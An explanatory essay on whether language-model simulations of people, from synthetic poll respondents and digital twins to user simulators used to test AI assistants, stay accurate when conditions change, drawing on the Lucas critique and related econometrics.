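# Do language-model simulations of people break down when conditions change?

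## How language models are used to stand in for people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of a particular kind of person. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used them to simulate people by describing a person and a situation to the model and treating its output as an estimate of what that person would say. Polling firms, companies and AI developers now do this too, mainly because collecting real answers is slow and expensive. According to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview.

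The difficulty comes when conditions change after a simulation is built, as can happen in the testing of AI assistants. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained models to play the human user on about 130,000 real conversations, then had assistants practise on these simulated users. The conversations came from a public collection described in *WildChat*, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering free chatbot access to anyone who agreed to share their transcripts. They collected it between April 2023 and May 2024, and about 76% of the conversations ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rest on GPT-4. The logs therefore record how much people explained to the chatbots of that period and when they gave up on them. People who use an assistant built in late 2026 may hand over bigger jobs, explain less, or check less of its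 work. A simulator trained on the old logs reproduces the old habits, so testing a new assistant with it may not show how well the assistant works for current users.

### From a description to a population

In the simplest simulation, a language model answers a survey question as a described person. The prompt might begin with "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and then give the question and the permitted answers. The model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce a different answer on a second run.

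To simulate a population, a researcher writes many descriptions of people, draws an answer from the model for each, and counts the results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named this method silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They gave the model short first-person life stories, and used the sampling to correct for training text that does not represent groups in their true proportions. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, describes other ways to get a spread of answers. Researchers can read off the probabilities that a model assigns to options A, B, C and D, ask it to write the answers of 30 people at once, or ask it to state the percentages directly. The same model can give different percentages depending on the method.

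A synthetic population is a set of simulated people whose described traits match those of a real population, though no member corresponds to a particular person. A digital twin is a simulated person built from detailed data about one real individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses the term for a base language model combined with rich information about that individual. In one project that Anthis and colleagues describe, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put each person's whole transcript into the prompt for their twin. Researchers can ask a twin and its real counterpart the same question and compare their answers directly, but they can compare a synthetic population with real people only group by group.

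A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. It needs a goal, such as getting a refund or a working piece of code, more than a biography. Unlike a simulated survey respondent, which may give only one answer, it has to respond to whatever the assistant has just written, so one odd reply alters the rest of the conversation.

### Prompting, examples and fine-tuning

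In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) used three methods to build simulators of users shopping for clothes with a chatbot's help. One of these, prompting, needs no training. The prompt contains the shopper's goal, the conversation so far and advice on behaviour, such as a reminder that real users are seldom wordy and an instruction to quit if the chatbot becomes too annoying.

At each turn, their second simulator finds the three stored human conversations most similar to the current one and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can imitate real shoppers. A similar method exists for opinion surveys. Miller explains that before asking a model how Democrats and Republicans feel about the morality of drinking, a researcher can show it how each party's supporters answered a related question about religion or drunk driving.

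Fine-tuning changes the model itself, adjusting its internal numbers to make real users' words more probable. Each message a user wrote becomes a training example, with everything that came before it as the input and the message itself as the target. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained on the user's half of each conversation instead of the assistant's half, which developers normally use; the title refers to this switch. They made K + 1 examples from a conversation with K user turns, using the extra one to train the model to produce a special end marker where the real person stopped writing. This turned about 344,000 WildChat conversations into just over a million examples.

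They also attached a one-line statement of what the user wanted, which another model, GPT-4o, wrote after reading the conversation. They experimented with how much detail to include. The simulator can't be steered towards the task under test without a goal, but it merely copies the details back if the goal spells out all of them. They settled on a general aim and left the wording to the simulator.

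Fine-tuning ties a simulator most visibly to one period and one assistant. But prompting also relies on the past, because what the model learned about shoppers or voters comes from text people wrote before its training ended.

### The user simulator as a probability distribution

Write $u_1$ for the user's first message, $a_1$ for the assistant's first reply, and so on, and let $c_t = [u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_t, a_t]$ be the conversation up to turn $t$. Let $I$ be the user's goal, or intent. A user simulator is then the distribution

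$$P_U(u_{t+1} \mid I, c_t),$$

the probability of each possible next message from the user, given the goal and everything said so far. Suppose the assistant has just asked a traveller for a booking code. The simulator might put 60% on messages that give the code, 30% on messages asking where to find it, and 10% on the traveller leaving.

The assistant has a distribution of its own, $P_A$, over its next reply. Leaving out the goal for brevity, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues write the probability of a whole conversation $T$ of $N$ turns as

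$$P(T) = \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} P_U(u_{t+1} \mid c_t)\, P_A(a_{t+1} \mid c_t, u_{t+1}).$$

The formula has separate factors for the user and the assistant, which makes simulation convenient. A developer with a new assistant replaces $P_A$, keeps $P_U$ and runs the conversations again. The simulated user responds to the new assistant's replies, because they are part of $c_t$, but the rule that turns the conversation so far into a next message stays fixed. If real people adopt a different rule once the assistant improves, the formula gives the probabilities of conversations between the new assistant and users who still follow the old rule.

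### The test loop

The best-known test of this kind is tau-bench (also written τ-bench), which Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, launched in June 2024. In one task, a simulated airline customer receives private instructions with an account name and a request to change the destination of the latest booking from Los Angeles to San Francisco, keeping the same travel day. If the airline does not allow that, the customer is to cancel and rebook. The customer is also told to be concise. The assistant receives the airline's rules, such as no changes to basic economy tickets, and tools for looking up, changing and making reservations.

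The two models then take turns writing to each other. In the formal description in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025), the exchange ends when the simulated user sends a termination signal or when the conversation reaches a maximum length. A program then checks the database. In the banking tasks that Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added in March 2026, for example, it checks whether the assistant opened the dispute, froze the card and issued the credit, regardless of how polished the conversation was.

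No human has to read anything, so a developer can repeat the test after every change to the assistant. But the score evaluates only the assistant, not the simulated customer. The simulated customer might supply a booking code immediately when a real customer would have to look for it. This would make the test easier for the assistant, and the database check cannot detect it.

A later version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), added a telecoms setting in which the simulated customer also has tools, so the assistant must talk the customer through some steps instead of doing everything itself. To make the customer's behaviour more realistic, it was tied to those tools and to what the customer could observe. The 2026 version includes phone calls, with accents, street noise and bad connections, and Sierra lets the tester set how patient the caller is and how readily the caller interrupts. Real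 callers' patience presumably depends instead on their past experience with phone bots.

### Who uses simulated people now

Sierra sells the same testing loop to its customers. A company can create mock users with different languages, goals and levels of comfort with technology, run them against its own assistant, and have another model grade the transcripts. It can also block the release of a new version that fails. According to Sierra's 2025 page *Simulations*, customers were running more than 35,000 such tests a day.

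Policy groups use synthetic populations to try out proposals and messages. In March 2026, Heartland Forward, a non-profit in Arkansas, published a national poll on maternal health that it had commissioned from the company Aaru, which simulated thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reported that 78.8% of Americans supported more federal funding to reduce maternal deaths and 52.6% trusted physicians as messengers on the subject. The poll-tracking site 50+1, explaining why it does not collect such polls, pointed out that the interviews were with artificial agents and that the press coverage looked like coverage of any other poll.

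The polling company Gallup and the start-up Simile built digital twins of about 1,000 members of Gallup's survey panel, using in-depth interviews that began in autumn 2025. Together, the twins approximate a random sample of the public. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter rule out using the twins for Gallup's published population estimates. They consider other uses, such as trying out survey questions before real people see them and testing how different groups might react to something new.

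### Matching people now and predicting how they will change

Four terms help describe what these users are relying on. Fidelity is how closely simulated behaviour matches that of the people it stands for, on a stated measure. A model of a supermarket's customers can have high fidelity on how many buy milk but low fidelity on how long they will queue before walking out. A regime is the set of rules, incentives or assistant behaviour that people are responding to when data is collected on them. A shop that starts charging for carrier bags, having given them away before, puts its customers under a new regime. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions behind a model and the conditions in which it is used. A bus company that plans its August service from term-time passenger counts has this problem. A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome, compared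 with no intervention. If a dentist texts a reminder to half the patients, chosen at random, and 90% of them turn up, against 80% of the others, the reminder has an effect of 10 percentage points.

People often confuse the claim that a simulation matches what people say now, under the present regime, with the claim that it predicts how they will change when something is done to them or around them. This is easy to do with the maternal health poll. Its figure of 52.6% trusting physicians is a claim about the present. A campaign that hires doctors for its advertisements because of that figure is relying on a treatment effect, the number of minds a doctor changes, which the poll did not estimate.

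A simulation that correctly estimates how many people hold an opinion may not correctly predict how that opinion will change, and vice versa. If support for a policy is really 40% and an advertisement raises it to 45%, a simulation that goes from 60% to 65% gets the advertisement's effect right but overstates support by 20 points. A simulation that starts at 40% and stays there gets current support right but misses the effect, which is what the campaign needs to know.

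Some critics think nobody can check whether a simulation will still work when conditions change. Stafford (2026), in *Predicting human behaviour*, reports the argument of Dokyun Lee, a researcher who doubts that language models can replace human subjects. A model that has seen how people behave in some situations can reproduce those answers and fill in the gaps between them, but Lee argues that this is no evidence about a new situation, which seems right. Lee also argues that there are no data from a new situation to test the model on. That is too strong, because a researcher can create the situation on a small scale, record what real people do in it, and keep those records from the simulator until the comparison. Meshi and colleagues call this counterfactual validation. They had people shop with a helpful chatbot and with a deliberately bad one, so that a simulator built on data from one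 could be tested on the other. Gallup plans a related test of how fast its twins' predictions get worse if nobody updates the twins as the world changes. Such tests are direct evidence only about the changes they include, so a developer who relies on one for a different change needs a reason to think the two changes are alike.

A user simulator that tests a new assistant has to stay accurate when conditions change. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of an AI agent's actions, counts the user's reply among those results. It calls the task "explicitly counterfactual" because the model has to give the reply that would follow if the assistant took a certain step. Robert Lucas raised the same problem with economic forecasting models half a century ago, arguing that a model fitted to behaviour under one policy can fail under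 the next because people adjust to the policy.

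## The Lucas critique and what it asks of a simulation

Economists in the early 1970s tested policies on large statistical models of the national economy. They fitted equations to post-war records, changed a tax rate or the growth of the money supply inside the model, and read off the effect on prices and jobs. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that these models forecast the next few quarters well, but argued that this was no evidence that they could be used to compare policies.

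### When the parameters depend on the policy

The standard method described the economy with an equation of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$ (output, prices, unemployment), $x_t$ holds policy variables such as tax rates, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random disturbance. The parameters $\theta$ are fixed numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. An economist would estimate $\theta$ from past data, run the model with a different series of tax rates, and compare the results.

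The comparison works only if $\theta$ stays the same when the policy changes. Lucas objected that $\theta$ summarises people's decisions. A household spends more of a tax cut if it expects the cut to last, so anyone who holds $\theta$ fixed while changing the policy is assuming that people go on expecting the old one. He proposed a pair of equations instead:

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t).$$

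The first equation is the policy rule, with its own random disturbance $\eta_t$. Its parameters $\lambda$ might include how far a central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up by a percentage point. A change in $\lambda$ alters the policy variables directly and, through $\theta(\lambda)$, how people respond to them. Data from years under an old rule $\lambda_0$ give an estimate of $\theta(\lambda_0)$. Under a new rule $\lambda_1$ the economist needs $\theta(\lambda_1)$, but more data from the old years only make the estimate of $\theta(\lambda_0)$ more precise.

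An invariant relationship stays the same when the regime changes, and economists call its parameters structural. A reduced-form model describes observed regularities without representing their causes. Economists were using reduced-form models as if their parameters were structural.

### A temporary tax credit and a permanent one

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, who made the best estimates of its effect, assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments used the credit to get firms to buy during a slump instead of later, which works best if firms expect the credit to end.

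This example uses a machine that costs \$100 and a credit of 10%. Lucas assumed an interest rate of 14% a year and that equipment loses 15% of itself a year to wear. The cost of using the machine for one year is the price paid, plus interest, minus the value of what is left at the end of the year. If a credit is available then, what is left is worth 10% less, because a buyer could get new equipment at the reduced price. In the last two rows of the table, firms know that the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one year.

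| What firms expect | Price paid plus interest | Value left after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, ever | \$114.00 | \$85.00 | \$29.00 |
| A permanent credit | \$102.60 | \$76.50 | \$26.10 |
| An occasional credit, now off | \$114.00 | \$83.30 | \$30.70 |
| An occasional credit, now on | \$102.60 | \$85.00 | \$17.60 |

The permanent credit lowers the cost of a year's use by \$2.90. Switching on the occasional credit lowers it by \$13.10, about 4.5 times as much. In Lucas's model, the equipment that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so investment also responds about 4.5 times as strongly. If the credit comes back almost every other year but never lasts, the ratio is about 7. Lucas thought slower adjustment by firms would lower the 4.5 ratio somewhat, but an economist who applied the permanent-credit estimate to a temporary credit would still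 greatly underestimate the response.

The credit is 10% in every case. The cases differ only in $\lambda$, which here stands for the chances that the credit will appear and disappear. As $\lambda$ changes, so does $\theta$, the response of investment to a credit of a given size.

His more famous example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his version, sellers see the price of their own product before they learn how prices in general have changed. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for extra demand and produces more. Output above its trend is therefore $s(\Delta p_t - \pi)$, where $\Delta p_t$ is inflation, $\pi$ is the inflation people expect and $s$ is a positive number. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 and people expect 2%. A year of 4% inflation then puts output 1% above trend, and decades of such data show a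 steady trade-off. But a government that aims for 4% every year gets no lasting increase in output, because $\pi$ rises to 4% and the difference becomes zero. An economist could not have foreseen this from the old data, because the equation fitted them well.

### Haavelmo's car

Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. Haavelmo (1944) had discussed the problem in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, where he called it autonomy, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. His example was testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The resulting formula could be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it would explain nothing about the engine and could fail as soon as any working part changed. It has little autonomy because it holds only while many other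 relationships hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy, since each describes one part of the mechanism regardless of what the other parts are doing.

Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. He imagined listing all the structures an economy might plausibly have. The larger the share of these structures in which a relationship holds, the more autonomous it is. A relationship derived by combining several others can never be more autonomous than the ones it came from, and is usually less so.

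He also explained why researchers are drawn to the fragile formula. A factor may be able to change behaviour a great deal, which he called its potential influence, yet show no effect in a set of records because it hardly varied during the period they cover. A model without that factor is simpler and fits just as well, so the researcher leaves it out, and the model fails when the factor later changes. User simulators face the same risk. WildChat, for example, has logs from only two families of model, so a simulator trained on it could match the logged users closely and still have learned almost nothing about how people treat an assistant that is far better or far worse.

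### Which relationships have to stay the same

Lucas still saw uses for past data. He wrote that his argument was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, where forecasters already coped with drifting parameters by re-estimating their equations often and correcting for recent errors. He also thought that past data could reveal $\theta(\lambda)$, provided that governments changed policy by clear rules that people understood. He was pessimistic about unannounced changes, which people discover gradually and in ways an outsider cannot predict. He concluded that policymakers have to tell citizens their plans if they want to forecast how citizens will respond.

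A model also doesn't need every parameter to be structural. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, revived a point that Jacob Marschak made in 1953 and named it Marschak's maxim. Many policy questions can be answered with only some combination of the underlying parameters, and only that combination has to stay the same when the policy changes. For example, a council that wants to know whether a higher parking charge will bring in more money needs to know how many drivers will still park at the new price, but doesn't need to know separately how much each of them dislikes the bus.

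Heckman also recalls that economists originally called a relationship structural only with respect to a stated class of interventions. The council's curve of drivers against price may hold for any charge between £1 and £5 but still shift when a tram line opens. So we can't say whether a simulator is structural until we specify the changes under which it must stay accurate.

### The dispute over how much it matters

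Few economists contest the logic of the Lucas critique, but they have disagreed for fifty years about the size of the effect. In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues describe how Keynesian economists defended the large models in the 1970s and 1980s with statistical work meant to show that the problem mattered little in practice. For *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper. They found virtually no evidence that confirmed the critique, and they presented British demand for money as a case where the evidence went against it.

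The American record looked puzzling too, because simple equations that predict the economy from its own past often seemed stable even though the Federal Reserve had changed how strongly it reacted to inflation. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, built an artificial economy to see whether both could be true. The people in it looked ahead, as the theory requires, and its central bank changed its rule about as much as the real one had. He then fitted a simple backward-looking model to the artificial data. The model's parameters changed, but usually too little for a statistical test to detect.

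An estimated relationship can stay nearly stable after a policy change if the change is small or if behaviour depends on it only weakly. In an illustrative version of the model where people were extremely forward-looking, the coefficient linking output to its previous value varied by 0.28 across three policy rules. It varied by 0.42 when Rudebusch doubled the effect of interest rates on output. The shifts were much smaller when people had more moderate foresight.

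In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) found that the usual tests for breaks in a model wrongly assume that its random errors are equally large before and after a policy change. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve became much tougher on inflation and the American economy became calmer, so the errors shrank. When that happens, the tests tend to miss real breaks. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found breaks in both artificial and actual American data. Their result greatly weakens earlier findings of stability that relied on the uncorrected tests. It does not show that the breaks were big enough to spoil a forecast, which was closer to Rudebusch's concern.

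Economists also disagree about how to respond to the critique. Many built models from individual people's goals and expectations, hoping that these would be structural. In a 1999 working paper, Estrella and Fuhrer reported that some of these models may be less stable across changes in monetary policy than the backward-looking ones they were supposed to replace. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, call the critique itself an overstatement that delayed useful research on steadying the economy. That may be too harsh on the 1976 paper, which does set out a way of evaluating policy. Similarly, giving a simulated user beliefs and motives does not by itself make its behaviour structural, so someone has to check whether it is.

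### When past surprises are enough

Economists can sometimes predict the effect of a new policy rule without a detailed model of people's motives. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) worked out a condition under which past policy shocks (surprise departures from the rule in force) are enough for this.

An older method imitates a new rule with a new surprise in every period. Interest rates follow the right path, but the simulated public keeps wrongly expecting the old rule. McKay and Wolf put all the shocks at the start, including news about later periods. Suppose a new rule would hold interest rates one point higher this quarter and half a point higher next quarter. The economist measures how people reacted in the past to a sudden rise and to news of a rise one quarter ahead. Combining the two shocks in the right proportions produces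 the new rule's path, and people expect all of it from the first day.

This method gives the correct answer if people respond only to the path of interest rates they expect, and not to whether a rule or a one-off decision lies behind it. That condition fails when people treat a policy decision as a sign of something the policymaker knows and they don't. The method also needs effects to be linear, so that doubling a shock doubles its effect and a cut has the opposite effect of an equal rise. Reproducing every possible path over twenty quarters would take twenty different kinds of shock. With only two, McKay and Wolf could still closely approximate several alternative rules for American interest rates, though not a rule that fixes the rate. The method is also poorly suited to permanent changes, such as a new inflation target.

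The older method is still useful in some cases. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, considers it most credible for short periods and moderate changes. A long run of large surprises in one direction suggests to people that the regime has changed, so they revise their expectations.

### An assistant whose error rate changes

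The same reasoning applies to an AI assistant, with the assistant's error rate as the policy and the users' checking habit as the response. All the numbers in this example are invented. An assistant gives a wrong answer 5% of the time. Users check 20% of its answers, right and wrong alike, and a check always exposes an error. The share of answers that contain an undetected error is the error rate $e$ times the share of answers that go unchecked:

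$$u = e\,(1 - c) = 0.05 \times 0.80 = 4\%.$$

A developer trains a user simulator on logs from this period and uses it to test two other assistants, one worse and one better. The simulator keeps checking 20% of answers for both, while real users learn how reliable each assistant is and adjust how often they check.

| Assistant's error rate | Undetected errors if users check 20% (simulated) | What real users check | Undetected errors with real users |
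|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the original) | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| 25% | 20% | 70% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 5% | 0.95% |

The simulator greatly overstates the harm from the bad assistant, because real users protect themselves, and slightly understates the harm from the good one, because real users become less careful. It still ranks the three assistants correctly, so these errors don't matter to a developer who only wants to choose between them.

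But the simulator can also rank assistants in the wrong order. Suppose an assistant errs 4.5% of the time but writes so well that users believe it errs 1% of the time and check only 5% of its answers. The simulator predicts 3.6% undetected errors, which is better than the original assistant, but the real figure is about 4.3%, which is worse.

A simple account of users' motives reproduces all these habits. Suppose a check takes two minutes. It is worth making if the chance of an error, multiplied by the time a missed error would waste, is more than two minutes. At a 5% error rate, users should check when a missed error would waste more than 40 minutes. The threshold is 8 minutes at a 25% error rate and 200 minutes at 1%. If 20% of questions have more than 40 minutes at stake, 70% have more than 8, and 5% have more than 200, users check exactly as often as in the table. The time at stake and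 the time a check takes stay the same when the error rate changes, so they are structural with respect to that change. The 20% checking rate is a reduced-form number because it depends on the error rate. Logs from the original assistant show that 20% of questions have more than 40 minutes at stake, but not how many have more than 8 or 200.

Under Marschak's maxim, the simulator has fewer things to get right. For this question, it only has to reproduce how users' checking habit changes with the new assistant. The simulated users can be too polite or too wordy without affecting the result, unless that changes the assistant's answers.

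A developer who does not know users' new checking habit can still report a range. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, recommends this for economic forecasts with unstable parameters. If users check between 5% and 70% of answers, the assistant that errs 25% of the time leaves undetected errors in 7.5% to about 24% of answers. For the one that errs 1% of the time, the range is 0.3% to 0.95%. Undetected errors cannot exceed total errors, so a wrong guess about checking habits throws the estimate off by more percentage points when the assistant errs often.

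The result of a trial also depends on when it is run. On the day the 25% assistant is released, nobody has learned to distrust it, so users still check 20% of answers and 20% of answers contain undetected errors, as the simulator predicted. As in the older economists' method, people are responding to a surprise while still expecting the old regime. A one-day trial would therefore confirm the simulator's prediction, but a trial two months later might refute it.

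A better trial, based on McKay and Wolf's approach, would tell some users in advance how often the assistant will err and for how long, vary both, and record how much they check. The results would apply to a real release if users care only about the error rate they expect, not the reason for it. I don't expect their formula to apply unchanged, because a jump in the error rate from 5% to 25% is too large to treat as a small, linear change, and developers usually intend a new assistant to be permanent.

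### New inputs, new habits and new people

Behaviour in the logs can change for three reasons, and they call for different repairs.

New inputs can change behaviour while habits stay the same. Suppose people check every answer that contains a figure and no others. If the old assistant put figures in 20% of its answers and the new one puts them in 50%, checking rises from 20% to 50%. In the notation for user simulators, the conversation $c_t$ has changed but the rule $P_U(u_{t+1} \mid I, c_t)$ has not. A simulator that learned the habit will predict this rise, but one that learned only to check 20% of answers will not. More varied training conversations would help the second simulator.

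The Lucas critique strictly applies when a change in habits or expectations makes the same person reply differently to the same message. The rule for the user's replies then depends on the regime and should be written as $P_U(u_{t+1} \mid I, c_t, \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes how the assistant generally behaves. The context $c_t$ includes the assistant's mistakes in the current conversation, but not the three months of mistakes that taught a real user to be careful. The developer cannot learn how replies depend on $\lambda$ from more conversations under the old regime, and needs either data from regimes with different error rates or a reliable explanation of why people check the assistant's work. Some researchers hope a language model can work out that explanation itself.

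A change in population can change the average even if no individual behaves differently. If half the users are cautious and check 30% of answers, and the other half check 10%, the average is 20%. If the assistant becomes popular with accountants and cautious users grow to 80% of the total, the average rises to 26%. The developer can correct for this by reweighting the simulated groups.

A rise from 20% to 26% looks the same in the totals whatever caused it. To identify the cause, a developer has to follow the same users over time and compare how they treat similar answers. Even then, the causes can overlap. If the less careful users give up on an unreliable assistant, the remaining users are more cautious on average, which appears in the figures as a change in population. But those users left because the assistant changed, so the old weights cannot predict who will stay. If the developer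 then trains the assistant on the simulator's reactions, the predictions help create the next regime, a problem known as performative prediction.

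## Whether a model that can reason escapes the critique

Logs from one assistant can't show how often people would check a worse one, but a language model has learned from far more than those logs. It may contain a usable account of why people check things, which it could apply to an assistant that nobody has tried. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) make the case for this in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational person of economic theory. An economist gives *Homo economicus* money, preferences and a situation, then works out mathematically what follows. With *Homo silicus*, the economist puts the same things in a prompt and runs the model.

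### The case for simulated people who can reason

Economists already had agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow rules that the researcher writes. A simulated shopper might buy bread whenever it costs less than $3. The Lucas critique applies to such a rule because the rule stays the same when policy changes. Horton and colleagues argue that language-model agents are less vulnerable because they are capable of "flexible reasoning about environmental changes". A simulated shopper told in the prompt that rationing starts next week may stock up on bread, even though nobody wrote a rule about rationing. In Lucas's notation, the researcher describes the new policy rule $\lambda$ in words and the model supplies the behaviour $\theta(\lambda)$.

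Horton and colleagues attribute this ability to training on published social science, with its theories and experimental results, and on ordinary writing in which people bargain, complain, plan and explain themselves. They quote the Book of Amos on traders who shrink the measure and raise the price, and Proverbs on the buyer who criticizes the goods and then boasts about the purchase. Economists usually distrust what people say about their choices, but Horton and colleagues reply that the internet also holds candid accounts of how people decide, along with records of purchases and ratings.

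In one of their simulations, an employer must hire one of two dishwashers. One has a year's experience and asks for between $12 and $17 an hour, while the other has none and asks for $13. A minimum wage of $15 raises any lower request to $15. Across 43 language models, simulated employers responded to the minimum wage by shifting toward more experienced workers, as real employers had in Horton's earlier field experiment. This shift is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because a fixed rule of hiring the experienced applicant unless that costs more would also produce it. The rule selects the experienced applicant at two of the six wage requests without the minimum wage and at four with it.

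Others make broader claims. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) presents language models as a replacement for hand-written rules, which researchers can write only for behaviour they already understand. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a simulated tax system whose citizens vote on who sets the rates, and claims that this mitigates the Lucas critique by letting the rules evolve with the economy. I don't think it does, because changing the rules inside a simulation gives no evidence that simulated workers respond to new rules as real workers would.

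Horton and colleagues accept that, without a correct causal model, no statistical procedure can guarantee good performance in a new setting. They recommend simulation mainly for exploring ideas, after checking the simulated people against real ones in a related setting.

### Text from past regimes

One objection is that people wrote the training text under old rules and about old products. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a model's answers as imitations of what a person might say, based on traces in that text. On this view, *Homo silicus* is a reduced-form model fitted to an unusually large set of records.

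But those records include writing about many regimes, including high and low inflation, shortages, price wars and many kinds of bad advice. Haavelmo's worry about factors that hardly vary in the records therefore applies less to a large library than to one company's logs. Coverage is uneven, though. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measured a model's knowledge by how much new data would be needed to predict equally well, and found that it was considerable for some household variables and much smaller for others. I expect text to cover reactions to unreliable advice well, but habits specific to the assistants of late 2026 badly.

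People also invent new habits. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) points out that simulated agents can recall their own history and revise their plans, but they acquire no lasting new skills because the underlying language model stays fixed. For example, a real user might discover after a month that asking two assistants every question exposes most errors, but a simulated user can discover this only if the model can already come up with the idea.

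### Two explanations for the same data

Two causal accounts are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data under current conditions. Suppose half of an assistant's answers are about medicine. Every medical answer carries a warning that it may be wrong, and no other answer does. In the logs, users check 60% of medical answers and 20% of the rest. The warning may make people check, or they may check medical answers more often whether or not there is a warning. The developer now plans to put the warning on every answer.

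| What makes users check | Medical answers, old assistant | Other answers, old assistant | All answers, once all carry the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| The medical topic | 60% | 20% | 40% |

No amount of data from the old assistant can show which of the two accounts is right, because all of its medical answers include a warning and none of its other answers do. A developer who predicts 50% will be off by 10 points whichever is right, and any other prediction risks a larger error.

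*Reliability and Identifiability in Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (Ishbulatov, 2026) proves a result of this kind for financial markets. It constructs two markets that produce identical data but respond differently when traders become more or less sensitive to news. If the two responses differ by $2\Delta$, any forecaster that relies only on the observed data must be wrong by at least $\Delta$ in one of the markets. The result explicitly covers forecasters based on language models.

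A language model may escape the critique because its training text contains more than observations. The text includes published experiments, perhaps on warning labels for food or medicines, and people's explanations of why they checked something. These help if a chatbot's warning works like one on a pill bottle, which is itself a causal assumption. Ishbulatov's own simulator avoids the limit similarly, by assuming the form of traders' responses. The theorem therefore shows only that the logs cannot supply the right causal account, not that a language model lacks it. The developer could test whether the model has it by adding the warning to a random tenth of the non-medical answers.

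### Reasoning better than people do

A model might understand the new regime perfectly and still go wrong, because real people are often slow, inattentive or bad at arithmetic. Better reasoning can therefore make a simulated person less realistic by default. Horton and colleagues asked simulated people what guaranteed sum they would accept instead of a chance to win $50. Real people tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. The more capable models, such as GPT-4o, often gave the mathematical average instead, which is $5 for a 10% chance. They reproduced the human pattern most clearly when the prompt described the person as "very bad at math". Weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, more readily gave answers that were far from the average.

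The errors don't always lean towards rationality. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated agents are less averse to losses than people are, but more impatient for rewards. A developer therefore can't correct the errors just by assuming that simulated users are too rational.

Horton and colleagues would respond that the prompt can fix this, since the same models did maths badly when asked to. They suggest finding the mix of simulated personalities that best matches real people in one setting, then using that mix in a related one. Manning and Horton have tried this with games. This requires the mix to stay the same when conditions change, which it may not if the share of users who pay attention depends on how bad the assistant's errors are.

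### What a prompt leaves unsaid

Changing one detail of a prompt can also change what the model assumes about the details the prompt omits. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, simulated shoppers for 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price. They first asked GPT-4o mini to fill in the missing details. When they raised a product's price, the model also filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a longer time before the product expired. An experiment on price has to hold these details constant, even though they may well vary with price in real shops.

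Gui and Toubia then compared simulated purchases with the answers of about 1,000 Americans. The real people bought less as the price rose. The simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less, and this remained true after the researchers excluded the price of zero.

They blame an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is priced at $6" might mean that someone has set the price to $6, or that the price happens to be $6. In the notation of causal inference, with $Y$ for the purchase and $D$ for the price, the experimenter wants $P(Y \mid do(D))$, but the model may give $P(Y \mid D)$, which also reflects whatever else tends to accompany a high price. If a researcher uses the same prompt to ask for both, even a perfect model must get one wrong whenever the two differ.

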